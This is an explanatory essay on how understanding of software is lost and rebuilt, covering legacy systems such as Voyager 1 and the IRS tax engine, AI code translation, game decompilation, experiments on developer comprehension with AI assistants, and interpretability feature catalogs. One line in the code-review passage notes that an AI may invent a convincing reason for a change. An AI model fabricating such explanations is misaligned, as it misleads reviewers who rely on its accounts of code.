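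Newcomers were also much more likely than experienced colleagues to read the design documents. A newcomer needs an overview, which a document can provide even when some of its details are wrong, and a mentor can point out which parts to ignore. LaToza and colleagues describe mentoring but did not measure how much it sped up learning.

When a developer is about to leave, there may be little time for any of this. This often happens with research software, which a doctoral student writes for a thesis and then leaves to the next student. *Sustainable Research Software Hand-Over* (Fehr, Himpe and colleagues, 2019), based on the writers' own experience as developers, recommends allowing time for a training phase. It adds that, depending on the size and complexity of the project, it can be worth paying for a period in which the old and new developers overlap.

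Most of their minimum requirements are about getting the program to run. The code should be in a known place and not only on the old student's computer. A short document should list the operating system, the other software the program needs, and its known limitations. There should also be a working example that covers all the main functions. Following the example through the code step by step teaches the new student something about the design that the old student never had to put into words. The new student can also run it again later to check that a change has not altered the results.

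Fehr and colleagues also warn about things in the code that only its author can interpret, such as unexplained numbers and old code that has been disabled but not deleted. Disabled code leaves the next student unsure whether an experiment still depends on it. A comment of a line or two can explain either, if the author writes it before leaving. When a small program becomes part of a larger one, they advise recording the approaches its developers tried without success. This would preserve some of the rejected alternatives that finished code leaves out.

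For larger projects, Fehr and colleagues want at least two people to have administrator access, and more than one person to be able to build and run the main version at any time. These rules prevent a project from becoming unusable overnight, but a second person who can build a program may not know why it works as it does. Fehr and colleagues don't measure how well any of their advice works, so people still have to judge from experience how much an overlap between departing and new developers helps, compared with good documents alone. Naur's industrial monitoring case, in which guidance and documents together were not enough, suggests that an overlap should include real work.

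## Can a program nobody understands be revived, or should it be rewritten?

Once everyone who understood a program has left, nobody can hand it over, so its owner can leave it alone, have a new team work out how to change it, or replace it. Naur thought that a new team could never recover a program's theory from documents alone, and that writing a new program would cost no more than trying to revive the old one. He gave no example to support either claim. Since then, several organizations have repaired, translated or replaced very old programs, and their experience provides a partial test of both.

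### Repairing Voyager 1

On November 14, 2023, the space probe Voyager 1 stopped sending readable data, although it was still receiving commands. Engineers could not inspect it, and a radio signal took 22.5 hours to reach it, so they waited almost two days for the response to each command.

NASA (2024) traced the problem to the flight data subsystem, one of three onboard computers from the 1970s, which packages Voyager 1's data before transmission. On March 1, 2024, the engineers sent a "poke", a command that made the computer try different sequences of instructions in case one of them got around the fault. According to SlashGear's *How NASA Fixed Voyager 1 From 15 Billion Miles Away*, the signal that came back two days later was hard to decode but turned out to be a readout of the computer's memory. The engineers compared it with an earlier readout and found that about 3% of the memory was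 corrupted. A single chip that held some of the program's code had failed.

Since nobody could repair the chip, the engineers moved the code to other parts of the memory. No free space was large enough for all of it, so they had to split it and change every reference to its old location. Suppose a routine occupies locations 100 to 199, and an instruction elsewhere sends the computer to 150. If the engineers put the first half at 700 and the second at 900, that instruction has to point to 900. The first half also needs a new instruction at its end that sends the computer to 900. If they miss one reference, the computer will try to execute whatever is now at the old location.

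The engineers started with the code for engineering data, which shows the state of the probe. They sent the code on April 18 and learned on April 20 that it worked, according to Space Daily's *Voyager 1 is still transmitting from more than 24 billion kilometres away*.

The most useful record in this repair was a copy of the program itself. Documents had also survived, and NASA had explained in December 2023 that engineers facing such problems often consult decades-old papers whose writers did not foresee today's faults. NASA did not mention in its announcement of the repair whether anyone who had worked on the original software took part, so the case can't show what a team could do with the records alone.

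The program was probably not dead by Naur's definition. NASA had operated the probe without a break since 1977, and although the staff changed, somebody was always in charge of modifications. The repair was meant to leave the program's behavior unchanged, so the engineers did not have to know why the computer packages data the way it does. They did have to know which memory, the "spare corners" in Scientific American's words, they could overwrite without breaking anything the probe still does. The Voyager team could clearly relate the code to the spacecraft and make one difficult, narrow kind of change, but it is unknown whether they could have justified the original design.

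### Old systems in government

Voyager 1 is one of a kind, but governments have thousands of old programs they need to keep changing. The US government spends over $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80% of it on running and maintaining existing systems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed 69 legacy systems for *Information Technology* (2025) and picked the 11 most in need of modernization. They are 23 to 60 years old, with a median age of 41. Eight use outdated programming languages. The Treasury's two systems, 59 and 51 years old, use COBOL, a business language from around 1960, and assembly language, which is close to the machine instructions of a particular type of computer.

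Fewer and fewer people can work in the languages old systems are written in. Kevin Walsh, who led the review, says in GAO's *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025) that old systems cost more partly because many staff who knew how to maintain them have retired or left.

GAO gave systems points for age and outdated languages, so we would expect the systems on its list to be old. The list is better evidence of how slowly agencies replace them. By February 2025, agencies had modernized three of the ten systems on a similar list from 2019, and four of the other seven are also on the new list. Only three of the 11 systems on the new list have a complete modernization plan. Incomplete plans most often lack a full account of what will happen to the old system. Walsh warns that an agency could end up maintaining both the old system and its replacement.

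In the UK, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) estimates that 28% of central government systems were legacy in 2024, up from 26% a year earlier. They often cost three to four times as much to maintain as modern alternatives, and the review cites the tax authority's COBOL contracts as an example. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Government services* (2025), legacy systems make up about a third of the government's technology but almost half of its cost. That figure may not include the time staff spend working around them. Replacement is slow here too. Computer Weekly's *Defra legacy IT* reports that the environment department, Defra, had updated 180 applications, with more than 1,500 to go.

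None of these figures is a count of dead programs in Naur's sense. The British definition of "legacy" covers systems that are out of support, too expensive, too risky or impossible to update, whether or not anybody understands them. Slow replacement isn't always due to lost knowledge either. Half of the respondents to the British survey said that money for fixing old systems often went to something else. The driver licensing agency, for example, had to spend it on new rules for electric vehicles.

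The review does describe one way governments lose a program's theory. In 2023 the public sector spent £14.5 billion on contractors, consultants and outside service providers, compared with about £5 billion on permanent digital staff. The review says using temporary staff makes it harder to retain institutional knowledge. A department may own a program for forty years while the people who understand it work for a supplier and leave when the contract ends.

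### What odd code is worth

The usual argument for keeping an old program is that its odd details often record past fixes. The Monday line in the library's program looks arbitrary, but somebody added it for a reason. A team rewriting the program might ask the library staff what they need, but people tend to list what annoys them about a program and leave out what already works. The staff might not mention Mondays, because notices have never gone out on a Monday.

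Outsiders can also misread a system's odd details. The Jackpot's *What It Really Takes to Migrate COBOL, and Why DOGE Will Fail* accuses DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, of wrong assumptions about how the Social Security system handles birth dates. It is a hostile opinion piece, but the mistake it describes is easy to make, because a strange value in an old database may be either an error or a convention that every clerk once knew.

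On the other hand, the reasons for some oddities no longer apply. If the library has since bought its scanning slot, a faithful translation of the old program will still include the Monday line, but a new team that asks when the staff check in books won't write it. Starting afresh forces programmers to ask how things work now, and by the time they finish, they have a theory of their own.

It is hard to know in advance how many oddities still matter in a real system. The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), learned some of this during two attempts to replace the same program.

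### Two attempts to replace a tax system

The IRS keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in the Individual Master File, which programmers wrote in the early 1960s. It tried to replace this program with the Customer Account Data Engine but gave up in 2009, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*. In a May privacy assessment, the IRS (2026) still described the Individual Master File as a "core IRS tax processing system". The failed replacement counts against a general assumption that starting again is cheaper. But projects can also fail because of bad management or a lack of money, so this failure doesn't show that the replacement's programmers misunderstood the old system.

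The next attempt was closer to a translation. In April 2016 the IRS set up a project to convert the two most complex programs of the Individual Master File, about 200,000 lines of assembly language, to Java, a widely used modern language. These programs post transactions to taxpayers' accounts and work out the results.

An IRS manager named Jian Wang developed a method for this kind of conversion, but then he left. In Federal News Network's *2018 could be the year the IRS crosses the final frontier*, Terry Milholland, a former chief technology officer, says the agency was "literally at the stage of converting assembler to Java" when Wang left. Federal News Network later reported that the IRS had patented the method. A patent is supposed to describe an invention well enough for others to use it, yet Milholland was frustrated that nothing seemed to be happening. The project was meant to free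 the IRS from its dependence on a few experts, but it had apparently come to depend on one. Wang's departure may not have been the only cause, because Milholland's own appointment ended at about the same time.

The project did recover. TIGTA's *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, explains how the IRS checked the new code. It ran the same data through the old and new programs and compared the outputs. The team sorted the differences into three groups:

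- mistakes in the new Java code
- faults in the old system's logic or data, some of which had never caused any trouble in practice
- differences that the team decided to accept, subject to tests that they did no harm to other systems.

The comparison could show that two outputs differed but not which was right. Somebody had to decide whether the old program's behavior was intended, by relating it to tax law and to the other systems that used its results. Some of the old system's oddities turned out to be plain errors. So even a project meant to reproduce the old behavior needed people who had part of the theory.

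The IRS wanted the new code to complete 38 processing cycles without a defect before running it alongside the old code. In 2023 the team realized that it would not meet this target in time. The chief information officer let the parallel run start in April 2024 anyway, while the team kept fixing defects. The run was due to end in December, so it would miss the peak of the tax season. The team also did not expect to finish testing the end-of-year cycles before the switch, which it had planned for January 2025. A forgotten special case is most likely to matter in unusual conditions like these. The IRS planned to keep the old programs ready in case the new ones failed.

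The switch came later than planned. The *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan* reports that the new engine has been in production since mid-2025. Replacing two programs had taken about nine years, and the IRS had estimated that a six-month delay could cost up to $70 million.

This rewrite worked, but it isn't the kind Naur recommended, because the IRS used the old program as its standard throughout. The old program wasn't dead either. According to the plan, new staff are increasingly unfamiliar with the old languages and the employees who know them are eligible to retire, but the IRS made the conversion while some of those employees were still there.

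The project mainly recovered the ability to change the program, by putting it in a language that many programmers know. The IRS expects its modernized systems to be easy to maintain with common technical skills, "assuming training in tax administration". That is a large condition, because a Java programmer can read the new code without knowing why the IRS treats two similar payments differently, and would have to learn that from tax law, colleagues or old records. New tax laws will be the real test, because programmers can't use the old program's output to check answers under a law it never implemented.

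### Translating old code with AI

AI has made the translation itself much faster. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) summarizes a May 2026 letter about a British trial of AI tools for repairing old code. Defra's teams completed nine months of work in four weeks, then continued without the science department's help. Four more public bodies have begun trials. In the US, the IRS has used AI tools to improve the performance of Java code it had converted from another part of the Individual Master File.

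But speed is no measure of how well people can maintain the result. Suppose a bank charges a 5% fee, and its COBOL program calculates the fee on a payment of €19.99:

0.05 × 19.99 = 0.9995

Unless the programmer asks for rounding, COBOL drops the extra digits, so the program charges €0.99. A Java translation that rounds to the nearest cent would charge €1.00. Comparing its output with the old program's would reveal the difference, and an AI system could correct the translation in seconds so that it also charges €0.99.

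Now the bank wants to round all its fees to the nearest cent. If the original programmer forgot to ask for rounding, the change is harmless. But the bank may have once promised its customers never to round up, or another program may check the day's fees by adding them up in the same way, and then the change would break the promise or the check. The translation passes every test in all three cases because the output is the same. Matching that output restores what the program did, but it doesn't reveal the reason for it.

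After the translation is finished, the tests that the team built for the comparison can still show whether a later change has altered something it should not have. They help with part of Naur's third ability, but they do not help the team decide what a new demand requires or which existing part of the program it resembles.

AI tools can also explain old code to the people who have to take it over. A technologist at Made Tech, a company that modernizes software for public bodies, says AI can explain how an old system behaves, which used to take weeks or months of work. Made Tech has reason to be enthusiastic because it sells such services, but it adds that teams still have to find out why a system behaves as it does and how that connects with real-world processes.

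There is little good evidence on how easy translated code is to maintain. Programmers have long complained of "JOBOL", Java that keeps the structure of the COBOL it came from, which Java programmers find strange and COBOL programmers can't read. AI can produce more natural Java than older, mechanical translators did. To find out whether that makes the code easier to maintain, researchers would have to give similar teams translated and freshly written versions of the same program and ask for the same changes over several years. Neither the British trial nor the IRS project made such a comparison.

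### Rebuilding the source code of games

People translating COBOL at least have the original source code, with its names and comments, while fans rebuilding an old video game usually have only the binary. The fans write source code for one function at a time, compile it, and compare the result with the corresponding part of the game. A function is finished when every byte matches.

Decompiling a video game used to take teams of volunteers years. By October 2026, hobbyists were doing it with AI, as 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026). TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the task suits AI agents because they can automatically check their work against the original.

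Byte-for-byte agreement is a much stronger result than the IRS could get from its tests, because two identical binaries behave identically on every input, including rare ones that nobody thought to try. But many different source texts compile to the same binary. If one line of a game reduces the damage to the player by a quarter, whoever rebuilds the source could name that quantity "armor bonus" or "easy mode". The compiler discards the name, so comparing the binaries can't reveal a wrong one.

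Compiling a program can also remove information from its calculations. A game programmer might have written 60 × 60 for the number of frames in a minute at 60 frames per second, but the compiler does the multiplication and stores only 3,600. Someone who reconstructs the source code can write 3,600 and match the compiled program perfectly without knowing whether the number is a time or a score. Anyone who then adapts the game to run at 120 frames per second needs to know which it is, because a time of one minute has to become 7,200, while a score of 3,600 points has to stay the same.

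In this case, people can find out by changing the number, playing the game and seeing whether a minute gets shorter or a prize gets smaller. Most of the world a game deals with is on the screen, so a patient player can work out what nearly every part of the code is for. With that knowledge, fans can move games to new machines and modify them. They can recover much of Naur's first and third abilities without documents or the original programmers, but they mostly can't recover the designers' reasons. A player can learn that the time limit is one minute, but not that the designers tried two minutes and found it dull.

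Volunteers who spent years rebuilding a game's source code presumably came to know the game very well. AI can now produce the same code before anyone has learned how it works, so the rebuilt source may start out as what Naur would have called a dead program. In October the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing and said that AI had broken the community side of the work.

Games are the closest of these cases to the revival that Naur called "strictly impossible". They are strong evidence against him if a revived theory only has to be good enough to explain what the parts of a program do and to change them. If it must also include the original reasons, he may well be right. His claim that a fresh start costs no more remains unproven, because nobody in these cases tried both revival and rewriting on the same program. AI has since changed the comparison by making it cheap to translate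 an old program or write a new one. The expensive part is finding out what the program should do, which depends on what is left to examine. Tax law is published and a game can be played again, but the only remaining evidence of a promise that a bank made to its customers in 1975 may be a missing cent.

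## What happens to people's understanding when AI writes the program?

When the developers of an old system leave, they take their theory of it with them. If AI wrote the program, there may never have been anyone who had such a theory. AI-written code is becoming common. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that its coding agent, Claude Code, had written over 80% of the code going into the company's codebase as of May 2026.

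Naur assumed that people who write a program come to understand it. They have to decide what each part should do, and when the program fails they find out where they were wrong. Someone who asks an AI system for the same program can skip much of this, though they may still learn a good deal from describing what they want and testing what they get.

### Cognitive debt

Cognitive debt is the gap between how well people understand a system and how well they need to understand it to do their work on it. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich et al., 2026) uses a working definition close to this one for both individuals and teams. The size of the debt depends on the work. Someone who only has to reword the library's overdue notices can safely know very little about the program that sends them.

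The term "cognitive debt" is modeled on "technical debt", the extra work that shortcuts in the code cause later. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) uses "cognitive debt" only for teams, whose shared understanding can weaken over time. The article adds "intent debt", a lack of written goals, constraints and reasons.

Suppose an AI system writes clean, well-tested code for the library's program. Anna asked for the rule about Mondays and remembers the reason for it, but Ben has never looked at it. If Ben has to change the rule, he has a cognitive debt, but the team doesn't as long as he can ask Anna. If she leaves without writing down the reason, the team has both cognitive and intent debt, although the code is still clean. If she leaves but wrote the reason in a comment that nobody else has read, the team has only cognitive debt, which Ben can clear in a minute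 by reading the comment.

Storey saw the same problem in a team of students in an entrepreneurship course, who got stuck in week eight because simple changes kept breaking other parts of their product. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to work together. The code may also have been messy, and student projects failed this way long before AI.

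### Searching for planted errors

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested 35 individuals, who were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of Java code alone and another with an AI chat, and for a third task only read the description. The three tasks were to remove a line break from the end of a text, turn percentages into grades, and calculate invoices. Because everyone worked under all three conditions (a crossover design), differences between people matter less. The researchers also varied the order of the tasks and which task went with which condition.

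The researchers told participants that the study was about code quality and efficiency, so that nobody would study the code more closely than usual. Each solution had to pass a set of tests. The researchers then planted errors, for example by adding one to a number or reversing a condition. They put four in each piece of code the participant had produced and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants had to find the errors by reading the code, without AI or any other help.

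| | Self-written | AI-assisted | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per error | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Found errors that participants put down to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |
| Wrong markings | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The times come from a statistical model that adjusts for the task, the order and the participants' experience. The raw averages were longer (37.1, 60.4 and 108.5 seconds), partly because a few people were very slow. The time difference between self-written and AI-assisted code was only just statistically significant.

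Participants understood AI-assisted code less well than their own, but much better than code they had never seen. Two of the three unseen solutions also came from an AI system, so the advantage of AI-assisted code over unseen code probably came from having worked on the task rather than from the code's style. Memory explains part of the advantage of self-written code. Someone who remembers that a line used to contain "less than" can spot the change without knowing why the line was there. The test covered little of what Naur meant by a theory, because participants compared code with a written description and did not have to justify a design or adapt the program to a new requirement.

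Participants took an average of 24 minutes and 41 seconds to program without the AI, and 14 minutes and 31 seconds with it. They then spent about 30 seconds longer searching for errors in the AI-assisted code. At that rate, a developer could return to the code about twenty times before losing the ten minutes saved. But participants also missed more errors in AI-assisted code, and a missed error can take up far more than ten minutes.

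The tasks were very small, and participants searched for errors in the same session in which they wrote the code. After a few months they would have forgotten some of their own code too, which might narrow the gap. The AI was a compressed version of Qwen3-32B with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, far weaker than the best models of late 2026. When the researchers gave it only the description of the grading task, it failed on all ten first attempts, so participants had to work to get a correct program. A stronger model would leave people with less to do and perhaps less understanding, though Oertel and colleagues point out that its code might be closer to what developers expect.

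### Why other experiments disagree

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what people learn about a library (ready-made code that programmers build on). They gave 52 developers two tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None of the developers had used Trio before. Half had an AI chat based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions, and this group scored 4.15 points lower than the other half on a 27-point quiz afterwards. The averages were 50% with AI and 67% without, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works.

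The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think helped them learn. The AI did not save a significant amount of time, because some people spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to it.

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, found no clear loss of understanding. They had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar 3,818-line web application, first without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and then with it. With Copilot, the students finished the first part in about half the time and passed an average of 7.2 tests out of 13 instead of 4.2. They scored 48% on questions about the application, compared with 52% without Copilot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with only 15 students, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.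 The students also already knew the application by the time they used Copilot, which may have hidden a loss.

Alakmeh and colleagues (2026) reached a similar overall result with 21 people in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*. As Oertel and colleagues summarize it, comprehension did not differ much between work with and without AI, but people who let the AI direct the work did well only while they could use it, and struggled to apply what they had learned to another task.

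*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, all with help from AI. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and the others used a chatbot that gave only general help with syntax, in snippets of up to five lines. When the students then answered questions about their own code, the agent users scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, a large difference.

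Next, the students had to extend their games without the agent, for instance by adding a reset button. This task comes closer to testing Naur's third ability. The agent users did slightly better on average, apparently because they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues controlled for how well the first version worked, the chatbot users did better. A good program can therefore make up for some missing understanding, at least for one small change.

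These experiments measured different kinds of knowledge. Balepur and colleagues asked about code the students had just produced, where writing by hand should help most. Qiao and colleagues asked mainly about existing code that neither the students nor Copilot had written. The tools also left people with different amounts to do. Balepur's agent could write the whole game, whereas about a third of Shen and Tamkin's AI users never asked for code. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a greater loss of understanding than their chat assistant did.

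### Delegating and questioning

Storey uses the term "cognitive surrender", which comes from the researchers Shaw and Nave, to mean accepting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Giving a tool a limited job, such as checking spelling, is different because the person still does the rest of the thinking.

In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the four people who had the AI write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. Another four, who kept asking it to find or fix their mistakes, took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven people who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two who had the AI write the code and then asked it questions about the code scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and their members chose their own approach, so people who already understood more may have asked better questions.

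The other experiments had similar results. In Qiao and colleagues' study, students who understood the application better switched from writing code to inspecting it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the rest. They spent 8% of their time reading Copilot's answers, while the others spent 24%. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people took longer to find errors if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts or kept more lines of the AI's code.

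Reading code carefully may not fully replace writing it. In Balepur's study, agent users who accepted changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, against 62% for those who let changes through automatically by sending another prompt. But the first group had also scored higher on an earlier web programming test, and they still scored below the chatbot users' average. Agent users whose code had a higher proportion of comments tended to understand it less well, although some said the comments showed them where to add a new feature.

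People may not choose the approach that teaches them most. In Balepur's study, people who used the agent recognized that they understood their code less well, but still preferred it because it was quick and easy to use. One student asked what the point of learning was when the AI could build the program for them.

### Working code that nobody has read

Reports from working developers are less rigorous, but they cover larger programs. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources from February 2025 to September 2026, most of them articles by practitioners. These describe code that works and passes its tests while nobody on the team can explain it. This lack of understanding becomes apparent when something breaks. One writer contrasts "a ten-minute fix when someone understood the system" with a four-hour investigation when nobody did.

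Code review gets worse too, because people can't read code as fast as AI writes it. When a reviewer asks the reason for a change, the author may not know it, and an AI may invent a convincing one.

This review can't show how common such trouble is. It was based on searches for phrases such as "loss of understanding", which were unlikely to find teams that had accepted unread code and done well. Many of the articles also responded to the same blog post by Storey, a coauthor of the review. In a follow-up post, Storey (2026) mentions that the programmer Simon Willison and others had described getting lost in their own projects.

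Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray (2026), in *Skills for the future software profession*, report similar concerns from two meetings, each with 30 to 40 researchers and industry practitioners. Participants observed that developers increasingly accept AI code with little scrutiny. In Oertel's interviews, ten people admitted they checked the AI's code only superficially, and one explained, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

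Some teams require that at least one person understand each change before it goes to users. One developer configured an agent to quiz people about new code and block the change until they can explain it. Others write the outline of each function themselves and let the AI fill it in, or never generate more code than they can review in one sitting. Several want people to stay closely involved where mistakes would be serious, as with payments and data deletion.

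To rebuild understanding later, developers take code they did not write and explain it to their colleagues, or two of them retype a complicated piece of it together and discuss it. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a prototype that guides readers along a path connecting users' needs, design decisions, code, tests and open questions. AI suggests stops and checks whether old ones are out of date, while people decide what matters. These remedies resemble the mentoring and joint work that Naur recommended, and most of them take some of the time that AI saves. Tavantzis and colleagues collected them as proposals and did not test whether they work.

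Lyu and colleagues studied developers who build coding agents, some of whom are considering a more radical approach called "regenerative software". A team would keep the specifications and tests and have AI rebuild the program whenever necessary. Naur recommended rewrites in which a new team would acquire a theory by writing the replacement. If AI writes the replacement instead, the specifications would have to contain whatever the team still needs to know.

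### How much understanding is enough?

Developers have always worked with partial understanding. They use libraries they have not read, copy snippets from websites, and work on large projects that nobody fully understands. Storey reports that some people go further and say understanding the code is often unnecessary, since managers have always had to trust their staff. On this view, a team needs good tests and changes small enough to undo more than somebody who knows every line.

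The experiments do not rule out this view. A thorough set of tests would presumably have caught many of Oertel's planted errors in seconds, whoever wrote the code. A team can also reasonably accept a large cognitive debt for a prototype it will discard in a month.

But a manager can ask an employee for reasons, and a popular library usually has maintainers who understand it. For AI-written code there may be no such person, though another AI system may be able to explain it. Tests also check only what somebody thought to specify. If somebody writes a test for the online shop in which the customer with the gift card owes €48, the wrong program passes. People must still judge whether a specification matches what users want, which is Naur's first ability applied to a specification instead of code. Roychoudhury and colleagues accept that this judgment is still needed, though they want checkable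 specifications to become the main basis for trust.

Working with AI can also lead people to learn more and write more down. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described work previously beyond their reach. They learned new skills with AI and put tacit knowledge into words to guide it, which should reduce intent debt. These are the developers' own impressions, and Microsoft sells an AI coding assistant, Copilot.

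Most of the junior developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that they learned less deeply through AI. In 12 of 13 accounts, they had stopped asking senior colleagues about syntax or libraries but still asked about project conventions, business rules and design decisions. If these accounts are accurate, the remaining conversations are the ones most likely to pass on a program's theory.

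### Large systems over many years

None of these experiments measured what happens to a large system over years of changes. Even the application in Qiao's study was a small fraction of the size of Naur's monitoring systems. Oertel, Balepur, and Shen and Tamkin tested individuals soon after they finished their work, not teams that had to rely on one another's knowledge. Participants also took the tests with little or no help from AI, whereas a maintainer in 2026 can usually ask an agent to find the error. The experiments may therefore exaggerate the practical harm of not understanding code, or miss harm that builds up as one poorly understood change follows another.

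A long comparison would need some teams to work without AI, which may be hard to arrange. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about a quarter still did, despite stricter instructions.

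## What do feature catalogs and circuit diagrams record, and what do they leave out?

Someone who asks an AI system for a program can at least say what the program is for, but nobody asked for the curve detectors in InceptionV1, the image-recognition network that Olah and colleagues studied. Researchers who examine a network are therefore building the first theory of it, rather than recovering one that its makers once had. They record their results in feature catalogs and circuit diagrams.

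Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the field to natural science, but researchers can repeat an experiment on a network exactly, which no biologist can do with a cell. They say a faithful explanation has to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, so an explanation that reaches the same outputs by a different route is wrong. The IRS's new tax software, by contrast, only had to produce the right results.

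For a network, Naur's first ability is explaining what in the input activates a feature and how the feature affects the output. The third is predicting what will happen if somebody switches a feature off or changes some weights. The second, explaining why each part is as it is, is harder because the explanation depends on how the network was trained. For example, a language model may have a feature for French text because French words usually follow other French words, so the feature improved the model's predictions.

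People need the training data to check an explanation like that. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) studied the model OLMo partly because its training data are public. Most models with downloadable weights don't have public training data, so readers of a catalog can test what a feature does but often can only guess why it is there.

### Making a feature catalog

Researchers begin by running the network on a large amount of text and recording its activity at one place, such as the output of a middle layer. For each token (a word or part of a word), this gives a list of numbers, x. They then train a sparse autoencoder, which turns x into a longer list of feature activities, f, and uses f to produce an approximation of x, called x̂:

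f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Training sets the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. The function σ turns negative numbers, and in some designs small positive ones, into zero. Each column of W₂ is one feature's "direction", the pattern of activity in the network that the feature stands for. Training tries to make the following loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared difference between the real activity and the approximation. S(f) measures the amount of feature activity, for instance by adding it up, and λ sets its weight. A higher λ leads to fewer active features and a worse approximation. Some designs instead fix the number of features that may be active.

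The loss does not measure whether people can understand a feature. Researchers hope that rarely active features will also be understandable, and many are.

Researchers choose the layer, the text, the number of features and λ. These choices are easy to write down, and papers usually list them but include less about the reasons for them.

Next, software finds the passages on which each feature is most active, and a person or a language model reads them and writes a label. This step requires judgment. When Neuronpedia labeled the neurons of a model trained on Python code, it wrote new instructions for the labeling model to get more specific labels, such as "for loop and its iterable". It also removed or replaced words in the sample code that the model had not been trained on, because they had led to examples nobody could interpret. Both decisions were sensible, and Neuronpedia explained them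 in its newsletter, but someone who looks up a single label could easily miss the explanation.

The choice of examples can also hide what a neuron does. In many recent language models, a neuron multiplies two numbers, either of which can be positive or negative. Gerstner and Schütze examined an OLMo neuron whose output weights favor the word "again". When both numbers were positive, the strongest examples, which included "door" and the end of "volcanoes", had no obvious pattern. When both were negative, which happened about 17% of the time, the strongest examples were clearly related to "again", such as "once" just before "again". A tool that collected only the largest positive and negative activity would have missed this pattern.

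Finally, researchers score the label. A language model reads the label and some new passages, then predicts which passages activate the feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used 100 active and 100 inactive passages for each feature. The average score was 0.72 out of 1, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. Guessing would get about half the passages right, so those labels were not much use.

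Even a high score shows only that the label predicts the feature's activity on passages like those in the test. It doesn't show how the feature affects the output or whether a very different label would have scored as well. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that automatic labeling gives plausible results even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

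A finished entry in a feature catalog usually contains a label, some examples and perhaps a score. A person who wrote the label may remember which other labels they considered and which examples did not fit, as the programmers in Naur's stories remembered things their documents left out. If a language model wrote the label, there may be nobody to ask about these details.

### A feature that misses the word "short"

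In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B model that seemed to detect words starting with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short", where a feature for that specific word was active instead.

To find which feature the model used to identify "short" as starting with S, researchers removed features one at a time and measured the effect on the model's answer. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. After they took the "starts with S" component out of that feature's direction, removing the feature had little effect. For this one word, the "short" feature had absorbed the function of the "starts with S" feature.

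The sparsity term in the loss causes this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, both present with strength 1. If each has its own active feature, the activities add up to 2. A single feature that points in the combined direction gives an equally good approximation with an activity of only √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favors the single feature, even though it makes the catalog more misleading.

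Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a small artificial example with four known features. The sparse autoencoder recovered the features perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. They also found absorption in every language model sparse autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had released.

Label scoring is unlikely to catch that the feature is inactive on "short". "Starts with S" would still be a good label for the feature, and a random sample of 100 inactive passages may well not include that word. A missed word is harmless in a spelling test, but if a feature labeled "deception" were inactive on one kind of deception, a reader who relied on the label might conclude that the model was being honest.

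### Different catalogs of the same network

A sparse autoencoder starts with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the seed, and matched their features as closely as they could. They counted a feature as shared if the two matched versions pointed in nearly the same direction, both in the weights that detect the feature and in the weights that use it to rebuild the model's activity. The pairs shared 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, a small model, and only 30% for sparse autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B.

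At least some of the other features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. It had no counterpart in the second catalog, so anyone who had only that catalog would not have known about it.

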